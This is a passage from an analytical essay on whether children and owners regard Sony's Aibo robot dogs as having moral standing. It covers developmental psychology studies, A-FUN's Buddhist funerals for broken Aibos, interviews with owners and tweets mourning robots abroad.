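Kahn, Melson and their colleagues offered two interpretations of the Aibo results. The first is that robots like Aibo may belong to a new ontological category, which people see as distinct from both living things and ordinary artifacts. In the preschool paper, Kahn and colleagues compare this to showing people an orange object and asking if it is red or yellow. Both answers are partly right, but the question leaves out the correct one. On this view, children who say that Aibo isn't alive but shouldn't be hit lack a word for what it is, but they aren't confused.

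The Robovie study provides some support for a third category. When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% of the children refused to choose, and one said that "he's half living, half not". But this child was still using the two old categories and may have been unsure which applied, just as people can be unsure whether a virus is alive without having a third category for it.

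Adults are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. In *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots* (2021), an earlier version of their study, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom point out that if robots have an in-between moral standing, people must grant them more than they grant artifacts. Even the youngest children did so, but adults rated the robot and the toy bear as equally incapable of suffering. In *Dogs or Robots* (2004), Bartlett, Estivill-Castro and Seymon found that adults saw Aibo as more like a machine, while children resisted this and saw it as closer to a dog. That looks more like two age groups disagreeing over which existing category to use than evidence of a new one.

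Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that today's adults did not grow up with such robots, and that today's children may keep their views when they grow up. They could also give up the moral part of the claim. The adults in Reinecke and colleagues' study credited the robot with much more self-control, memory and planning than the bear, so they may well have a separate category for things that think but don't feel, though belonging to that category would not give Aibo moral standing.

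### Is caring about Aibo second-rate?

The second interpretation is that children's moral relationships with robot pets will be impoverished. Kahn and colleagues gave two reasons. First, caring about Aibo, like crying over an old car, is "derivative" because it draws on ideas of life and personality that children may need to learn from people and animals first. Second, time with robots may replace time with creatures that have needs of their own. Kahn told The Christian Science Monitor that relationships with robot pets would be only "partially moral", because a real animal's needs teach children "that their own desires don't always come first".

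The first reason depends on confusing where an attitude comes from with what kind of attitude it is. Children probably learn concern for frogs by extending what they know about people, but that doesn't make the concern any less moral. If a seven-year-old refuses to hit Aibo because she thinks the blow would hurt it, she is wrong about Aibo, but her concern is as direct as it would be for a puppy. "Derivative" better describes the concern of a child who knows that Aibo feels nothing and cares about it only because of what it reminds her of.

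The second reason is a prediction about how children will develop, and it could be true even if every child in these experiments sincerely thought that Aibo could be wronged. But it depends on robots replacing animals and people, and 45-minute sessions can't show whether that happens. A child who can't have a dog because of an allergy may lose nothing by getting an Aibo instead.

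## How owners respond when an Aibo breaks down for good

Most of the children in the experiments spent less than an hour with Aibo, but owners may have lived with theirs for years before it stops working. Some then pay for repairs, and some throw it away. Several hundred have sent theirs to a company that takes broken Aibos apart for parts, but only after a Buddhist priest has held a funeral for the robots.

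### How the funerals began

Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, founded A-FUN, a company that repairs products their makers no longer support. Satō Narumi's Nippon.com article *Remembering AIBO* describes the company's first Aibo repair, which took four months because nobody there had worked on the robot before and they had no parts or plans. Word spread, and orders came in from all over Japan.

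*In Japan, robot dogs are for life*, an AFP report (Suzuki, 2015), describes Hideko Mori, 70, one of the owners who needed help after Sony ended its repairs. When her Aibo stopped moving in May 2014, she emailed a former Sony worker in the robot's voice, asking if it had "no choice but to die like this". Her email was a joke as well as a plea on the robot's behalf. A-FUN fixed the Aibo in two months, and Mori told the reporter how happy she was to have him home.

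A-FUN at first bought old Aibos at online auctions for parts, but then owners began to donate theirs. Emiko Norimatsu, who runs the company with Nobuyuki, traces the donations to a few owners who each gave up an Aibo so that A-FUN could repair others. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung (2024) report in *The Lifecycle of Social Robots* that these owners told her, "We also have to shed blood." A-FUN needs five or six donor Aibos to refurbish one.

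Nobuyuki Norimatsu was reluctant to dismantle robots that people had treasured, and wanted to pay respect to them and pray for their souls first. This had a precedent in the memorial services, called *kuyō*, that Japanese temples have long held for worn-out sewing needles, dolls and other objects that have served people for years.

### The service at Kōfuku-ji

Owners send their broken Aibos to A-FUN, often with a letter giving the robot's name and describing how it spent its life. *Fido funeral* (Suzuki, 2018), another AFP report, quotes two of these letters. One owner was relieved that someone would pray for the robot. The other wrote, "Please help other AIBOs," and had been close to tears when deciding to say goodbye.

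Staff hang a tag with the family's name and home town around each robot's neck. They line the robots up on an altar at Kōfuku-ji, a temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, and lift each one's head so that it faces forward and looks dignified.

*Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes the April 2018 service, which the anthropologist Daniel White attended. The robots sat on three tiers covered in white linen, facing about fifty people. The priest, Ōi Bungen, chanted from the Lotus Sutra, then walked along the row waving prayer beads to free the robots' spirits from their bodies. He read a prayer he had written and talked informally about what robots can teach people about life. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra, assisted by two robot dogs. At some services Ōi has also put pliers, wire clippers and circuit testers on the altar because he thought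 they might suit the robots better than fruit and flowers.

A-FUN's staff then pack the robots into boxes and take them away for parts. They remove nothing before the funeral.

Few owners seem to attend the funerals. White and Katsuno write that A-FUN's employees outnumber them, so in April 2018 there can't have been many more than two dozen owners for over a hundred robots. *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*, a National Geographic article (Burch, 2018), describes the staff as surrogates for the families. Most donors, then, mail in their Aibo, perhaps with a letter, knowing that somebody else will say a prayer.

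The sources disagree about how many robots the services were for. The first, in January 2015, was for 19 according to AFP but 17 according to Satō and Burch. In a Japanese article on repair by Mohri and Norimatsu (2025), *AIBOにみる「修理の心得」*, Norimatsu dates it to January 2014, but Mohri's introduction gives 2015. For April 2018, White and Katsuno counted 109 robots and AFP 114. AFP and National Geographic both put the total by then at about 800, which looks too high. April 2018 was the sixth service, so the four between it and the first would have had to average nearly 170 robots. Norimatsu was planning to hold the fifth when he had about 150. Emiko Norimatsu more recently gave a figure of 60 to 70 robots a year, which is plausible because A-FUN has held about one service a year since 2018 and reached its thirteenth in fiscal 2024.

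Even 800 Aibos would be only about half a percent of those Sony sold worldwide by 2006. According to Emiko Norimatsu, many disappointed owners had already got rid of their broken Aibos before A-FUN began repairing them. The funerals are therefore evidence about an unusually devoted minority of owners.

### Whose sake is the funeral for?

Prayers for an Aibo's soul seem to serve the owner more than the robot. Norimatsu told AFP that he wants to "return the souls to the owners" and then use what is left as a machine, an idea he repeats in his 2025 article. In 2015 he had said that owners feel their Aibos have souls for as long as they are together. On this account, the soul is something like the owner's emotional investment in the robot, and the rite withdraws it so that an engineer can work on the robot. Satō says the soul goes to heaven, which similarly lets the owner part with the object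 without lingering attachment. Emiko Norimatsu says the main aim is to give owners closure.

A-FUN's rule against taking parts before the funeral is harder to explain as comfort for the owner, since most owners aren't there to see whether the company follows it. The rule could express a sense that the company owes the robot something, but it could equally be a promise to the owner, or the respect people show to cherished objects in general. Temples also hold services for needles, and presumably few people who attend think a needle can suffer.

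The talk of "organ donation" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because A-FUN encourages it. Emiko Norimatsu told Kamino and colleagues that the company says "donation" so that customers won't feel they are "discarding" their Aibos. Some owners clearly care about other Aibos or their owners, like the one who asked A-FUN to help other Aibos. But a growing number of donors are the children of dead owners. They would feel guilty about putting a parent's beloved Aibo out with the burnable garbage, and that guilt seems more likely to be about the parent than the Aibo.

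A-FUN also finds new homes for Aibos that still work. It calls the new owners "foster parents", expects them to cherish the robot, and forbids them to resell it. An animal shelter might set the same terms for a dog's sake, but A-FUN's terms may serve mainly to reassure the person giving up the robot. Sony announced its own programme for returned Aibos in 2023. The official who runs it told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that owners feel as if they are sending off "their own child", though this is his description, not the owners'.

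### Amusement instead of belief

Ōi's statements about Aibo are hard to reconcile. He told AFP that all things have "a bit of soul", but told Satō that Aibo is a machine without feelings that "acts as a mirror for human emotions". In his prayer, he says there is no difference between animate and inanimate objects, and he ends by addressing Aibo and "the spirit seemingly within the machine". White and Katsuno explain that the Japanese phrase leaves open whether there is a spirit.

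White and Katsuno argue that trying to resolve this is a mistake. When they pressed Ōi on how Aibo had helped him understand Buddhist teaching, he said it was through *jikkan*, roughly "knowing by feeling", and then added "Divine mercy" as a punchline. They connect this to *seimeikan*, a "sense of life", which Sony's engineers designed into Aibo by making it surprising and sometimes disobedient. Sony gave the robot four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood, and its owners added death as a fifth. In White and Katsuno's view, participants in the rite enjoy treating the robot as alive while knowing that it is artificial. They call this attitude amusement, meaning a cultivated openness that includes play and enchantment, not mockery.

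This fits the organisers well. Ōi said in 2015 that he was "thrilled" by the mismatch between new technology and an old ceremony, and he explained the services to White and Katsuno by citing Johan Huizinga, a historian who thought play was central to culture. Matsunaga, a technology consultant, told them that the reason for thinking possessions have spirits was simply "because I want to think so".

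But the article mostly quotes priests, engineers and enthusiasts. It includes much less from the owners who sent their robots to A-FUN, and the one who wrote about tears doesn't sound amused. Amusement also doesn't rule out a moral attitude, since someone could pretend for fun that Aibo is alive and still feel uneasy about throwing it away. The article does show that a person can lead a funeral for Aibo without believing that it was ever alive in the ordinary sense. Taken literally, Ōi's prayer covers the pliers on the altar as well as the robots, so it gives Aibo no special standing.

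### Owners who expect the loss

Kamino and colleagues interviewed 13 robot owners, aged 31 to 76, in the Tokyo area in 2023. Eight had the 2018 Aibo. The others had a LOVOT, a soft robot on wheels, or a RoBoHoN, a small humanoid that doubles as a phone. The researchers asked the owners how they imagined their relationship with the robot ending.

Several owners were afraid that their Aibo would break down for good. One woman said that if hers no longer woke up, it would feel similar to losing a pet. Another had chosen Aibo over a real dog because she dreaded a dog's death, and she now dreaded the end of Sony's support. Some owners were stockpiling spare parts. These responses show attachment to Aibo, and the harm the owners feared was to themselves.

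Most of the owners, many of them older, worried more about what would happen to the robot after their own deaths. Three friends with Aibos had promised to look after one another's robots. A RoBoHoN owner found it sad that other people might treat such robots as bulky waste. Before buying her LOVOT, another owner had asked whether she could arrange for it to go back to its maker, who she said "will not mistreat it".

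These worries are better evidence of a moral attitude than the fear of losing the robot, because a dead owner can't miss it. But people also make plans for their books and photographs, and can hate the thought of a stranger throwing them away. To tell moral concern from attachment to a possession, an interviewer could have asked whether it would be wrong to mistreat the robot once nobody who had loved it was left. Like the story about aliens and Robovie, that question would remove the most obvious human stake in how the robot is treated.

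One man inherited his mother's Aibo. While she was dying in hospital, the staff allowed no human visitors but let the robot stay, and she spent her last moments with it. He and his wife still play with it at the hour when his mother used to. He looks like her, and Aibo kept mistaking him for her and, as he saw it, coming to search for her every day. "It was tough to see," he said, so they erased its memories.

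The daily routine honours the mother. The erasure is more ambiguous. The couple might have wanted to end the robot's distress, but the husband mentions only their own. The wife said she regretted that Aibo now celebrates a different birthday. She said she often worries about what will become of it when she dies, because they have no children to take it on. Then she laughed and added that she turns it on and off "all the time at my convenience".

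Her laugh suggests that she noticed how oddly her worry about Aibo's future fits with switching it off when it gets in the way. It doesn't prove that she thinks Aibo can't be wronged, because she may regard switching it off as putting it to sleep.

Norimatsu once replaced the scarred face of an Aibo he had repaired, but put the old one back after the owner complained that this was not "our child". Emiko Norimatsu says that owners see such scars as proof of a life shared with the robot. The new face did not harm the robot, so the owner can hardly have objected for its sake, but it did remove part of the history that made this Aibo irreplaceable.

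For *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo*, Miyazawa and Yoshie (2026) interviewed five owners whom they found through social media and personal contacts. Owners felt a temporary sense of loss while their Aibos were away for repair, and compared the repair to "hospitalization". Sony uses the same comparison, and its app shows an Aibo under treatment with an ice pack on its head. The owners described missing the robot, but the study doesn't report anyone fearing that it was suffering.

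Both samples are very small and consist of people in Japan who agreed to talk about robots they were fond of. Neither study reports asking them whether an Aibo can be wronged. The studies show that owners grieve or expect to, but we have to guess at their moral attitudes from remarks like the one about mistreatment.

### How much does Japanese culture explain?

Gygi (2018), in *Robot Companions*, disputes a popular explanation of the funerals, that Japanese people find it natural to mourn a robot because Shinto has led them to believe that objects have spirits. He argues that the picture of Shinto as an ancient, egalitarian nature religion owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. He also notes that many Japanese factories held consecration ceremonies for new industrial robots in the early 1980s, but dropped them once robots had become common. The ceremonies would have continued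 if they had reflected a settled belief that robots have spirits.

Gygi also draws on fieldwork among Aibo owners by the anthropologist Kubo Akinori. At one gathering, an Aibo pushed its head through a paper screen, and its owner blamed its reckless personality, whereas an engineer would have blamed a sensor. Yet the owners did not attribute life to their robots. They found them "enigmatic", which is closer to the amusement that White and Katsuno describe than to a doctrine about spirits.

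People outside Japan mourn robots too. In *Death of a Robot*, Carter, Reig and colleagues (2020) collected English-language tweets about the end of Opportunity, a NASA rover on Mars, and of two home robots, Jibo and Kuri. They compared these with tweets about the deaths of celebrities and famous animals, and about the Notre-Dame fire. They removed names and other identifying details from a sample and asked 354 people what each tweet was about. They also counted how often the wider set of tweets contained "R.I.P." or "rest in peace".

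| Subject of the tweets | Guesses that it was a human | Tweets with "R.I.P." |
|---|---|---|
| Three celebrities | 92–96% | 51–72% |
| Three famous animals | 76–85% | 52–56% |
| Opportunity | 63% | 9% |
| Notre-Dame | 54% | 0.4% |
| Jibo | 45% | 5% |
| Kuri | 38% | 4% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that people mourn robots in much the same words as living things but withhold some phrases. The similarity is less impressive given that readers mistook tweets about the burning cathedral for tweets about a person more often than they mistook tweets about Jibo. People evidently use the language of bereavement for many things they don't think can be wronged. The rarity of "R.I.P." suggests that most mourners still distinguished a robot from a creature that had died. The study also included fewer than 200 tweets about Jibo and fewer than 100 about Kuri, and most of those who mourned Opportunity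 had never been near it.

Some owners of other robots abroad reacted much like Aibo owners. A woman who had found her Jibo irritating told the Taipei Times (2019) that her heart broke when it announced that its servers would shut down. She compared the robot to a husband's annoying dog that "you realize you actually loved".

People used more moral language when a robot was vandalized. Fraser, Zeller and colleagues (2019), in *How do we feel when a robot dies?*, studied tweets about hitchBOT, a talking robot that hitchhiked around several countries until vandals destroyed it. They found few differences between cultures in sentiment toward the robot, and concluded from the reaction that people saw its destruction as morally wrong. But vandals also wrong a robot's makers and everyone following its journey, so the reaction doesn't show whether people thought the robot itself was wronged. A child's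 objection to throwing Aibo in the garbage is ambiguous in the same way.

Japanese culture therefore doesn't seem necessary for mourning a robot, but it gives owners a recognised way to do it. An Aibo owner in Japan can send the robot to a temple, where a priest will treat the loss as real. *AIBO Robot Mortuary Rites in the Japanese Cultural Context* (2018), by Elena Knox and Katsumi Watanabe, links these funerals to Japanese and Buddhist ideas of the robot as a companion and as partly animate, according to Carter and colleagues' summary. Elsewhere, people who lose an artificial companion often find that nobody takes their grief seriously, which *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) calls "disenfranchised grief".

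Culture might still affect moral attitudes, even if funerals are weak evidence of them. *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined how moral care for robots in the United States and Japan relates to animism and to the view that humans matter most. As its title indicates, these values affect moral attitudes differently in the two countries. The study addresses moral standing more directly than the studies of owners do, but it concerns robots in general, not an Aibo that someone has lived with for ten years.
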